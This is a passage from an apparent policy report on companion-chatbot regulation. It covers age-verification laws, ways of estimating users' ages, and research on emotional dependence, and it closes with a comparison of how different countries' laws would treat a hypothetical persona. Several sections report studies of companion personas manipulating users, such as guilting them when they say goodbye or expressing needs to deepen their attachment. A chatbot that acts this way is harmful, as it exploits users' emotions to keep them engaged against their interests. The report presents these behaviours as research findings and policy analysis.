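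American states have passed broader laws. The Texas App Store Accountability Act requires stores to verify the age of account holders and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads almost any app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must report significant changes, including material changes to an app's functionality or user experience, so that the store can ask the parent again. Adding a romantic mode to a homework helper would probably require new consent. This rule is useful for companion apps, whose characters can change a great deal after a parent has approved the app.

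A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, comparing it to requiring every bookstore to check every customer's age at the door, according to Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025). The Fifth Circuit let the law take effect on 28 May 2026 and gave its reasons a week later in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). Two of the three judges reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users pay with their data. The First Amendment protects commercial speech less strongly, so Texas needed only a "reasonable fit" between its restrictions and its goal of protecting children. The third judge agreed with the outcome but did not join the reasoning.

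On 6 July Justice Samuel Alito declined to block enforcement of Texas's age verification law, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the appeals court has since heard arguments on the appeal itself. The court does not appear to have decided it. Even a final victory for Texas would not settle whether a state can restrict what a chatbot expresses, because an app listing proposes a transaction and most conversations with a persona do not.

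Four other states have laws that start in 2027. *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, covers three of them. Under California's law, by contrast, parents enter a child's age bracket on the device and the operating system passes it to apps, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026).

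| State | Start | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force during the appeal | Age verification and parental consent; the attorney general enforces it |
| Alabama | 1 January 2027 | Similar to Louisiana's law; the attorney general can make rules on how stores verify age |
| California | 1 January 2027 | Age bracket set by a parent and sent to apps |
| Utah | 6 May 2027 | Only private lawsuits; checks extend to existing accounts |
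| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | Developers may generally rely on the store's information about age and consent |

While a trade association was challenging Utah's law in court, the state gave up its own power to enforce it. The association then dropped the case, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy* (2026). With no state official to sue, companies may be unable to argue that the law is unconstitutional until a parent sues them.

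The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, which is separate from an American bill of the same name, would require social networks and video platforms to verify users' ages. An EU official has said that chatbots would also need some form of age assurance.

### Apple's and Google's own rules

Since 24 February 2026, Apple has blocked downloads of 18+ apps in Australia, Brazil and Singapore until it confirms the user is an adult, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Blocks 18+ App Downloads in Australia, Brazil, and Singapore* (2026). Apple's block in Australia began more than six months before the deadline. Google first offered developers in Australia an age signal that did not itself block downloads, according to the identity-technology vendor ShareRing. eSafety says Google will also introduce age checks on Google Play.

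Apple's review guidelines also prohibit overtly sexual or pornographic material, and Google Play prohibits apps that contain or promote sexual content. Google also requires AI apps that generate content to let users report offensive output inside the app. These rules apply even where no law requires them, but Grok's sexually explicit character and reported 12+ rating suggest that the stores enforce them imperfectly.

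Wrong ratings weaken any law that relies on them. A University of Sydney study found that 20% of the top 100 games on Apple's store and almost half of those on Google Play had the wrong age label, according to Information Age's *Apple begins App Store age checks in Australia*. Companion chatbots are harder to rate than games, because a reviewer can play through much of a game but cannot read a chatbot's future conversations. Apple's block also does not apply to apps that their developers rate 16+.

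### Ways around the stores

A child who can't install a companion app can often open the same service in a browser. Replika and Character.AI both have websites. CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* describes a growing ecosystem of pornographic chatbots outside the well-funded companies. Apple and Google ban pornographic apps from their stores, so the web is the obvious place for these chatbots. Search engines could make the sites harder to find, but teenagers could still get links from friends.

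Downloadable models are even harder to control. A user can install a language model on a home computer, write a persona for it and chat without any provider. Nobody checks the user's age, and a regulator cannot withdraw a copy that has already been downloaded. Setting this up takes some skill and a fairly powerful computer, so a determined 16-year-old is more likely to manage it than a 10-year-old.

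App-store control works best against popular apps whose makers want to stay in the stores. Those makers, and every website, still need a way to tell which users are children.

### How companies establish age

The simplest age check asks for a date of birth. This collects little information, but a child can lie, and Replika's users could try again after a refusal. The proposed US federal GUARD Act would not accept a typed birth date or a ticked box, according to *AI companion and chatbot app age assurance regulations* (Chen, 2026). Chen works for Persona, a company that sells age checks.

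Companies can also estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI uses signals such as how long an account has existed and what time of day its user is active, according to Ambrose. Users the system judges to be probably under 18 are moved to a restricted version of ChatGPT. An adult moved by mistake can take a selfie to regain full access. Most adults never have to do anything, but the company has to analyse everyone's activity.

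Facial estimation uses software to guess a person's age from a selfie. Its accuracy varies with image quality, age, gender and region of birth. Ambrose cites an accuracy rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds at Yoti, a large provider of such checks. That figure covers only minors, so it does not show how many adults the software mistakes for children. A company can catch more minors by requiring an estimated age of at least 21 or 25, but many people in their early twenties will then fail.

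Documents are more accurate. In Singapore, Apple accepts a credit card or a scan of a passport, driving licence or national identity card, but not a debit card. But some adults have none of these, and a document reveals much more than an age. A thief may also steal the scans. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* cites the data breach at the chat service Discord as a recent example of this risk. Georgia's chatbot law limits this risk by requiring companies to delete the documents and data within 24 hours, according to Chen.

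An app store can check age once and pass the result to many apps. Apple's tool gives a developer the user's age category and the method used to establish it, according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*. A company that makes a companion chatbot then learns that a user is 13 to 15 without seeing a passport. But the store also passes on mistakes, so if a mother sets up the family tablet in her own name, every companion app on it may treat her son as an adult.

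These signals also make it harder for a provider to avoid legal duties by not knowing its users' ages. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) explains that the federal children's privacy law covers services directed at children under 13 and services with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting data from children under 13. Wiley's lawyers advise developers to consider whether a signal that a user is under 13 brings them under that law.

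### Known minors and presumed minors

California's SB 243 protects users the provider knows are minors, so it treats anyone of unknown age as an adult. New York's new law instead requires users to prove they are adults before they get the restricted features. The proposed federal SAFE KIDS Act would also treat unverified users as children, according to Senator Curtis's office (2026).

A law that does not require age verification can still lead to it if the law imposes duties that depend on knowing a user's age, because a cautious company may decide to check everyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation makes this argument about the proposed CHATBOT Act, which imposes such duties but says it does not require age verification.

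Some invented figures show how much the choice matters. Suppose a companion service has 1 million users, including 100,000 minors, and its age check misclassifies 5% of minors as adults and 5% of adults as minors. Assume that nobody reveals their age in any other way, and that minors and adults are equally likely to take the check.

| Users who take the check (invented figures) | Rule for unchecked users | Minors who get the adult version | Adults who get the minors' version |
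|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Treat as adults | 100,000 | 0 |
| None | Treat as minors | 0 | 900,000 |
| Half | Treat as adults | 52,500 | 22,500 |
| Half | Treat as minors | 2,500 | 472,500 |
| All | Either | 5,000 | 45,000 |

If everyone takes the age check, the two rules give the same result. The service wrongly restricts nine adults for every minor it wrongly lets through, only because it has nine times as many adults as minors. Almost a third of the 140,000 people in the minors' version are adults.

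The rules differ only in how they treat people who skip the check. Under a law like New York's, most errors involve adults who refuse to show a document, so a more accurate check would barely help them. Under a law that protects only known minors, most errors involve children whom nobody checked. The provider can reduce these errors by checking more people, but it has little reason to unless the law requires it.

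Retries let more minors through. If every minor could take the check twice and the errors were independent, 9,750 would pass instead of 5,000. Real errors probably aren't independent, since a 17-year-old who looks 20 will still look 20 on the second try. Errors also cluster near the age limit, so a check with a 5% error rate would let through far more 17-year-olds than 11-year-olds.

### The dispute over age checks

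Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), opposes age checks for all users. Asking adults to identify themselves to use a chatbot exposes personal data and excludes people without documents. It also deters people who want to stay anonymous, which is a bigger problem for companions than for most apps because users confide in them about sex, illness and despair. Some laws require checks only for sexual or violent conversations, but Ambrose doubts that companies can sensibly decide which conversations qualify. A teenager's questions about sexual orientation could trigger an age check.

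The EFF goes further and calls all age-verification systems dangerous. Critics also doubt that checks work. Ambrose notes that children often get around bans, and Reason (2025) argues that mandatory identity checks would drive young Americans to unsafe platforms overseas. That is plausible because people can easily get around national rules with a browser or a VPN, but neither source measures how many children would move. Some, particularly the youngest, would probably give up.

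One argument for age checks is that children lie about their age, and many companion chatbots can hold sexually explicit conversations with them, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. eSafety has also heard of children as young as 10 talking to chatbots for up to six hours a day. In eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant compares Australia's codes to the protections children have offline.

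Her comparison and the Texas judge's comparison to a bookstore are both fair, because they describe different laws. Apple's check in Australia applies only to apps rated 18+, much as a shop checks the ID of people buying alcohol. Texas requires a check before someone can download any app, even a dictionary. The Australian approach harms privacy much less, but it protects children only if apps are rated correctly.

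ITIF's alternative is a "child flag". A parent would mark a device as a child's, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block that content. Adults would not have to prove their age. California's system is similar. The flag's weakness is that it depends on parents, and the children most at risk may be those whose parents are least involved. If parents flagged 60,000 of the 100,000 minors in the invented example, 40,000 would still get the adult version, but the service would restrict no adults by mistake.

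A sensible compromise would be to require stronger proof of age for more harmful features. Erotic role-play could require an identity document or a reliable signal from the app store, while a parent's flag or an estimate from behaviour could be enough to turn on break reminders. This would leave some children with the ordinary adult version of a companion, so it is acceptable only if that version is reasonably safe for a 15-year-old. Adults who fail a check also need a quick appeal, as China requires, because a wrong result can cut them off overnight from a persona they have talked to for years.

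## What is known about measuring and reducing emotional dependence

China bans providers from inducing emotional dependence, and the EU may soon ban it for minors. To enforce either rule, officials have to distinguish dependent users from those who are merely fond of a persona. Published figures range from 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users to 63% of a set of companion conversations, mostly because researchers counted different things. Here, dependence means that users find it hard to stop and that the habit harms them or crowds out other people, but few measures capture both.

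### Questionnaires, hours and distress

Most researchers measure emotional dependence with questionnaires. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale asks whether people are preoccupied with the chatbot, struggle to control their use, hide it from others, or turn to the chatbot to relieve anxiety. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) traces the scale to tests for internet and gaming addiction, which borrowed their criteria from drug addiction. Critics object that such scales can label heavy use a disorder even when the person can control it.

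The scales may also miss people who say they are dependent. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing measures. But participants mostly described dependence as constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks, which differs from needing a persona's affection, so the mismatch is limited evidence about companion chatbots.

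Time of use is the easiest measure for providers because they already have the logs, but it is a poor guide to emotional dependence. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults on Character.AI. More intense use overall was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. Users' stated purpose is also an imperfect measure, since only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, yet 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

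Suh and colleagues also found that why people use AI matters more than how often. They surveyed 114 adults a year after a five-week chatbot experiment. People who had earlier reported stronger motives of any kind for using AI had more problematic use a year later. Turning to AI to manage feelings accounted for much more of that link than how often people used it. This result may partly reflect how problematic use was measured, because the scale itself asks about turning to AI for emotional relief.

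Distress on losing access is closer to what people ordinarily mean by dependence. Researchers can ask users about it or observe it when a service closes. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), users who saw their AI as a partner or family member wrote about its loss in the language of grief, while those who saw it as a tool complained about functions. Such distress shows attachment, but it does not establish that the attachment was harmful, since people also grieve when a friend moves abroad.

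China's rule names the displacement of other people as the harm, and cause and effect are especially hard to separate there. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people with smaller social networks were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, but they may have had few friends before they started. Researchers can't determine which came first from a single survey, so they have to follow the same people over time or randomly assign them to different chatbots.

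### Looking for dependence in conversations

Providers can also run classifiers, programs that label messages, on their users' chats. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Platformer calculated that 0.15% of weekly users was about 1.2 million people.

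OpenAI's estimate covers only what people reveal in their messages, so it can miss dependent users, such as someone who has stopped seeing friends but doesn't mention it. OpenAI accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, and it warns that later figures may not be comparable. It has not given outsiders the data they would need to check the estimate.

False positives matter a great deal when a condition is rare. Suppose that 0.15% of a million users are dependent, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (these accuracy figures are invented). It would flag 1,350 dependent users and 9,985 others. If a provider sent China's extra warning about dependence to everyone flagged, about seven users who weren't dependent would receive it for every one who was.

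OpenAI also reported that an update cut unsatisfactory replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. This figure measures ChatGPT's replies against the company's own standard, so it does not show whether any user became less dependent.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), by Nguyen, Li and colleagues, is the most detailed public work on detecting emotional overreliance. The team studied 114 conversation histories that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and found at least one in 63.2% of the histories. They found signs of harm connected to the relationship in 10.5%.

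The two most common behaviours were sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which is how most people would use a companion app, so the 63% is not a rate of dependence. Serious cases were concentrated in a few relationships, with five histories containing 60.7% of all flagged messages.

Language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well. They missed the other two entirely: users saying they no longer need to talk to other people, and users returning compulsively. These two are probably the closest of the 14 to what legislators fear. Annotators had found only five examples of the first and one of the second, so there was little to test on. The test sets also contained one positive example for every four negative ones. Positive examples are much rarer in real conversations, so a provider should expect more false alarms.

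### What the randomised trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that people usually cite on emotional dependence on chatbots. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

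The design had small effects, some of them counterintuitive. Among people who spent the same time chatting, both voices led to slightly lower emotional dependence than text, and dependence was lowest with the engaging voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones did.

In the finding that made the news, people who chatted longer were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign people to longer or shorter use, so loneliness may have led people to chat more. Average loneliness and socialising both fell a little over the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

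A later paper, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), evidently used the same trial to study whom people want to confide in. Among participants assigned to personal topics, preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. With open-ended topics, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed in the group with non-personal topics, which suggests that the conversations themselves caused the shift.

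This is good evidence that routine use of a general-purpose chatbot can change whom people say they would turn to. Whether they then confided less in their friends is unknown. The two papers also show that the findings depend heavily on the measure used. Personal conversations shifted people's stated preferences furthest towards AI, but they also lowered scores for emotional dependence compared with open-ended conversations. A regulator could therefore cite the trial for or against letting a chatbot discuss a user's private life.

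The best test of how a chatbot's character affects people comes from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of one language model to make five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and acted eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

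People at first rated the warmer versions as more engaging, but this advantage shrank by 62% over the month, while the difference in attachment grew. Sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm versions than with the cold ones. People who had used the warm versions also wanted more AI companionship in future. At the end of the study, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did.

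The researchers found that 23% of people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they describe as a sign of dependency. Warmth accounts for only a little of this, as the pattern was about four percentage points more common among people given a warm version than among those given a cold one. The effect was about twice as large when people had a warm chatbot and also discussed emotional topics, as users of companions usually do.

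Kirk and colleagues therefore give lawmakers evidence that providers can design chatbots to increase attachment. They do not show that this attachment was harmful, because warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Colder versions were not always better, since attachment peaked at moderate warmth and 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

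All these participants were adults, and most had no long-standing relationship with the chatbot they were given. The closest thing to evidence on teenagers is *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, which analysed 3,930 Reddit posts. Some posters described comfort and practice for real relationships, while others described harm to their sleep, schoolwork and friendships. The study used a language model to guess from the text which posts came from teenagers, and people who post about a problem are not typical users.

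### Manipulation when users say goodbye

The evidence is firmer on one tactic, manipulating users who try to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.AI and Chai. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a persona and then say goodbye. Of 1,200 farewells, 37% drew a manipulative reply. Some personas tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving.

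The team then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app, so a company that uses them may get longer chats but lose customers.

A fourteenfold increase in activity after a goodbye is small in absolute terms if people normally do almost nothing at that point. The experiments measured only a single delayed exit, and nobody followed the participants to see whether they became dependent. The tactic also requires the user to say goodbye, which happened in only 12% to 23% of conversations in three other datasets. That share passed half in the longest conversations, so the tactic is most likely to reach the heaviest users.

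Interviews suggest what emotional dependence is like over months. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said their companions often expressed needs of their own, which made the users feel responsible for the AI's well-being. One companion constantly asked a user to reassure it of her love. When another user's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much the concert meant to her. These accounts cannot show how common such behaviour is.

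### How good is the evidence of benefit?

De Freitas had earlier reported that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, mainly because users feel heard. In that research, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week, which is long enough to show relief but too short to show whether people become dependent on the companion.

In Kirk and colleagues' longer trial, warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the effect faded over the month and left no lasting gain in health. People assigned to talk about emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to talk about politics.

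Companion chatbots may still help the people who value them most. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults, many of whom presumably were not very lonely, so the average could hide a large benefit to someone like a housebound widower. Still, anyone who discounts the link between heavy use and loneliness as mere correlation should be equally wary of users' reports that a chatbot helps them.

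### Do reminders work?

New York's three-hour notice and similar duties elsewhere are based on the assumption that people will become less attached if they remember the persona is software. No published trial appears to have tested whether such reminders reduce dependence.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, think it is wrong to assume that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot helps them. They point out in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, that people in relationships with chatbots already know this. Many confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip, so a reminder could encourage the disclosures that deepen attachment.

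They also think reminders can hurt, because telling an isolated person that his only source of support is not a person may make him feel more alone. In the worst case, they warn, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who longs to be with the chatbot. This danger is plausible, but its frequency has not been measured, and they want research on when to send reminders. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) similarly suggests that repeated reminders may spoil support that people find meaningful.

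Others favour reminding users that the chatbot is artificial. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of real chat logs, recommends pauses and such reminders to limit emotional engagement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that chatbots periodically break character, though it says the effect needs testing. Kirk and colleagues' trial offers some indirect support, because a month with a warm chatbot made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, and a reminder might correct that belief. But knowing that the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief among the Reddit users Namvarpour and colleagues studied.

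The wording and timing of disclaimers probably matter. *CompanionSim* (2026) cites evaluations in which boilerplate disclaimers often had limited effect. A notice at sign-up carries less risk than one that interrupts a user who has just described a bereavement. A state can reasonably require, on grounds of honesty, one plain statement that a chatbot is artificial, whether or not the statement affects dependence.

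### Time limits and memory

The case for time limits rests mainly on the correlation between long use and dependence, which does not show that shorter sessions would help. The thresholds in the laws are also far above the amounts of use researchers have tested. Kirk and colleagues found growing attachment with five to ten minutes a day, and the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged under 28 minutes. These people would probably never have seen a break reminder set for two or three hours.

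Time limits may still help someone who chats for six hours and sleeps badly. California's default cap of two hours a day for children would free some of their time, which a message they can dismiss may not. But a hard cut-off could end a conversation while a child is in distress. No trial appears to have measured either effect for companion chatbots.

Removing a chatbot's memory is the only remedy that has been tested directly in an experiment. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to chatbots with or without access to their earlier conversations. Participants easily noticed the difference, but memory mostly had no effect on attachment and had none on health, though it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. The warm versions also seemed to know their users better, even without memory, so a provider that removes memory but keeps the warmth may change little.

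Shi and colleagues still want regulators to cap memory across sessions in emotionally supportive conversations, because memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. A four-week experiment with an assigned chatbot may be too short to rule that out. Someone who has told a persona about two years of his life has more to lose than a participant with 20 short chats. But the New York and EU limits on memory can hide earlier warning signs of suicide or illness, and the best available experiment gives little reason to expect much benefit from them.

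### Which duties rest on evidence

| Legal duty | What researchers have tested | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Let users leave without pressure | Manipulative farewells keep adults chatting (De Freitas and colleagues) | Evidence of manipulation; effect on dependence unknown |
| Limit relationship-building behaviour | Warmth increases adults' attachment, with no measured harm to health (Kirk and colleagues) | Partly evidence; precaution for minors |
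| Cover general-purpose chatbots | Personal talks with ChatGPT shift stated preferences towards AI (Shi and colleagues) | Evidence |
| Remind users that the chatbot is not human | No known trial of the effect on dependence | Precaution |
| Break reminders and time limits | Heavy use correlates with dependence (Fang and colleagues) | Precaution |
| Restrict memory | Mostly no effect on adults' attachment (Kirk and colleagues) | Precaution |
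| Identify dependent users | Detectors tried on 114 histories (Nguyen and colleagues) | Precaution; accuracy in real use unproven |

Precautionary measures can be sensible, particularly for children, because researchers cannot ethically test on them a chatbot designed to make them dependent. Such measures are easier to defend when users lose little. Requiring a persona to accept a user's goodbye takes away almost nothing, but banning memory removes a feature that is useful and sometimes protective, so a ban needs better evidence than is now available.

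Providers could supply much of that evidence. In a state that does not require reminders, a company could show them to a random half of its adult users for three months, then compare the two groups' loneliness, contact with friends and success in reducing their chatbot use. It would have to watch for distress and stop the trial if the reminders did harm. Legislators could also require such a trial before extending a reminder duty to everyone, because no comparison group remains once every user must see the reminders.

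## One character tested against each country's rules and norms

Nell is a hypothetical companion persona. She remembers past conversations, says "I missed you" when the user returns, plays his girlfriend, and asks him to stay a little longer when he says goodnight. She writes nothing sexual, and the app makes clear that she is software. Her users are a 15-year-old boy, a 25-year-old man and a 72-year-old widower. None of them is in crisis, and the provider has reliably checked their ages.

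Nell's provider also sends every notice and break reminder that the laws require and has a working crisis protocol. The table therefore compares only how the laws treat the relationship itself, on which they differ most. Its entries describe law in force on 5 December 2026 unless marked with a later date or "proposal". The rows for Italy combine the Garante's decisions with the EU law that applies there.

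| Place and user | Remembers past talks | "I missed you" | Plays a romantic partner | "Please stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 | Legal; off by default from July 2027 | Legal; ban from July 2027 | Legal; ban from July 2027 | Legal; ban from July 2027 |
| California, 25 or 72 | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| New York, 15 | Legal; ban on using personal details from January 2027 | Legal; ban from January 2027 | Legal; ban from January 2027 | Legal; ban from January 2027 |
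| New York, 25 or 72 | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| China, 15 | Legal | Unclear | Ban | Ban |
| China, 25 or 72 | Legal | Unclear | Legal | Ban |
| Italy, 15 | Legal with a valid basis for using the data | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Italy, 25 or 72 | Legal with a valid basis for using the data | Probably legal | Probably legal | Unclear |
| EU proposal, 15 | Proposal: off by default | Proposal: unclear | Proposal: probable ban | Proposal: probable ban |
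| EU proposal, 25 or 72 | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Australia, any age | Legal | Legal | Legal; probably adults only if she can turn erotic | Legal |

New York's ban for 15-year-olds is stricter than California's because it lacks California's allowances for reasonable precautions and for parents who switch memory back on.

For the 25-year-old man, only China has a clear ban, which covers just Nell's plea when he says goodbye. The widower gets little extra protection. In China, the provider must give him guidance and prominent risk warnings. The EU's AI Act bars companies from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, which could help him if Nell's pleading did him significant harm. Some older people do become strongly attached to AI characters. Asia Times mentions a 75-year-old man in China who asked his wife for a divorce because of an AI-generated avatar.

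Saying "I missed you" is the hardest behaviour to classify. New York's law deals with the sentence itself, because it implies that Nell has feelings. The Chinese rule and the EU proposal depend on how such sentences affect the user over time. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. A 2025 study of Chinese companion users, summarised by Asia Times, found that frequent use both reduced loneliness and increased dependence. Harm can therefore be hard to identify, because an official could find dependence in a user who is better off.

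Legislators have paid a lot of attention to romance. U.S. Senate (2026), the text of a bill on Senator Jon Husted's website, covers simulated romance with a minor and conduct likely to make a minor see the chatbot as "an emotional partner". Another bill, published by the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, defines an AI companion partly by persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment. Nell fits that part of the definition.

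But most teenagers may not want romance from a companion. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality a phrase defining the next year of AI regulation* draws on a 2025 survey of 1,009 British companion users aged 13 to 18 and concludes that the typical AI companion is a confidant rather than a lover. If Nell's provider changed her from a girlfriend to a best friend, the boy could probably keep her in Shanghai, including her memory, but in New York he would still lose nearly everything that made her Nell.

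The plea to stay matters most to people who already find it hard to leave. In the YouGov survey, 59% of French teenagers who use AI companions said they spend more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who use general-purpose AI, according to Galissaire. Just Security notes that Oregon and Washington will act against a related tactic, messages that simulate abandonment, from January 2027, but only for minors. Pressure at goodbye is also the tactic with the strongest experimental evidence, but the experiments were on adults, whom only China clearly protects.

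### Differences in strictness and true conflicts

A provider that wanted one version of Nell for the whole world could resolve many of these differences by following the strictest rule. Two rules conflict only if one requires what the other forbids. New York will forbid Nell from pleading with minors to stay when they say goodbye, but Australia permits it, so Nell can comply in both places by answering "sleep well" instead.

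Every difference in the table works this way, because no country requires a persona to be romantic, to miss anyone or to object when a user leaves. Laws can conflict only where one requires the provider to do something, such as notice despair or contact a parent. Each law generally covers users in its own territory, so opposite duties seldom apply to the same conversation. The test therefore matters mainly for products with a single worldwide version and for users who travel.

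#### Memory of a minor's chats

No law requires Nell to remember the boy's favourite song, so a version of Nell that forgets it complies everywhere. But to follow the escalation rules in Oregon, Colorado and Georgia, a provider needs a record of earlier warning signs, and New York appears to forbid the chatbot from using that record with a minor. These rules conflict for a provider that wants one design worldwide.

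Storing chat transcripts that Nell never uses seems compatible with both China's rule and New York's. China entitles users to copy their chat history, so the provider must keep it. New York restricts what the chatbot uses, which is different from what the provider stores.

The EU proposal would be harder to work around. According to Roeingh, it covers "information or analysis" from a minor's earlier chats, so a provider could not replace the transcript with a short note that the boy is lonely. The safety exception would still allow a note that he had talked about suicide, and California's definition of memory also excludes such information. An equivalent exception in New York would remove the conflict with Oregon without letting Nell remember anything else about him.

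#### Monitoring of emotional state

China requires providers to notice extreme emotions and signs of excessive dependence in users of any age. The GDPR restricts such analysis where it reveals health information, but generally allows it with explicit consent. A provider that gets explicit consent can comply with both.

A user who refuses consent is the difficult case. The provider's duty under China's rules does not depend on his consent, and the GDPR's exception for protecting someone's life applies only if he is incapable of consenting. The provider could formally resolve the conflict by refusing him the service. But the GDPR also requires consent to be freely given, and it is doubtful that his would be if refusing meant losing a companion he has had for two years.

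Detecting dependence may require less intrusive monitoring than detecting despair. A provider can count hours of use without reading any messages, and that count is probably not a health detail or a personal matter, so it should be compatible even with New York's limits on memory. But hours are a poor measure of dependence, so a provider that relied on them alone might not meet the Chinese duty well.

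New York's ban on raising a minor's emotions unprompted usually doesn't conflict with China's duty to calm a distressed user. If the boy types that he is terrified, Nell's reply is prompted by what he wrote. The rules do seem to conflict if the software infers panic from his voice while he is asking about homework. China would expect a calming message, which New York seems to forbid unless the signs suggest suicide or self-harm and trigger the state's crisis protocol. An exception for any sign of acute distress would remove this conflict but lead to some unwanted questions about how he feels.

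#### Alerts to guardians

China requires providers to contact someone in an emergency, and this duty applies to all three users. According to City-Yuwa's translation, the provider must contact the boy's guardian and, for the two men, the person they named when they registered. The duty also covers major financial losses, so the provider might have to call the widower's daughter if he told Nell he was sending his savings to a fraudster.

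None of the other laws in the table appears to forbid warning a parent that a 15-year-old's life is in danger. Just Security reports that OpenAI already alerts linked parents in cases of acute distress and, rarely, alerts the police. For minors, then, the laws differ in strictness but do not conflict.

Alerting an adult's family is legally harder in Europe, because telling a daughter about her father's despair discloses his health data, and the GDPR generally requires his explicit consent for that. The provider can ask for consent when he names his emergency contact, which resolves the conflict unless he later withdraws it. Chinese officials could interpret the privacy condition in their country's rule to allow an alert to a different adult when a boy fears his guardian.

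#### Political content

Under this test, political content produces no conflict. China's political bans limit what Nell may say, but none of the other laws requires her to discuss the forbidden subjects, so she could comply in every country by avoiding politics.

That result shows a limit of the test, which measures whether one character can legally comply everywhere but not what users lose when it does. If a user in Milan said his cousin had been arrested in China, Nell would change the subject because of a law that gives him no protection. The rule's territorial limit removes this problem, since a provider has no legal reason to make Nell avoid the topic in Italy.

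China's requirement that training data conform to "core socialist values" is harder to confine to China. A provider that trains a single model for all countries would apply that restriction abroad too, whatever instructions it gave Nell in each place.

### Whether the laws follow national attitudes

Several writers attribute the differences to national values. Asia Times describes China as taking responsibility for its citizens' emotional safety, the United States as trusting informed users, and the EU as applying general principles. Xin draws a similar contrast between China and the United States. Both descriptions of the United States fit the laws of 2025, but they fit New York's 2026 law much less well because it leaves a 15-year-old almost no choices.

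In *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (2025), Folk, Wu and Heine found that students of East Asian background expected to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot more than students of European background did, and were more approving of someone else who bonded with one. A second study found a similar gap between adults in China and Japan and adults in the United States. The East Asian participants were more inclined to see human qualities in technology, which statistically accounted for the difference.

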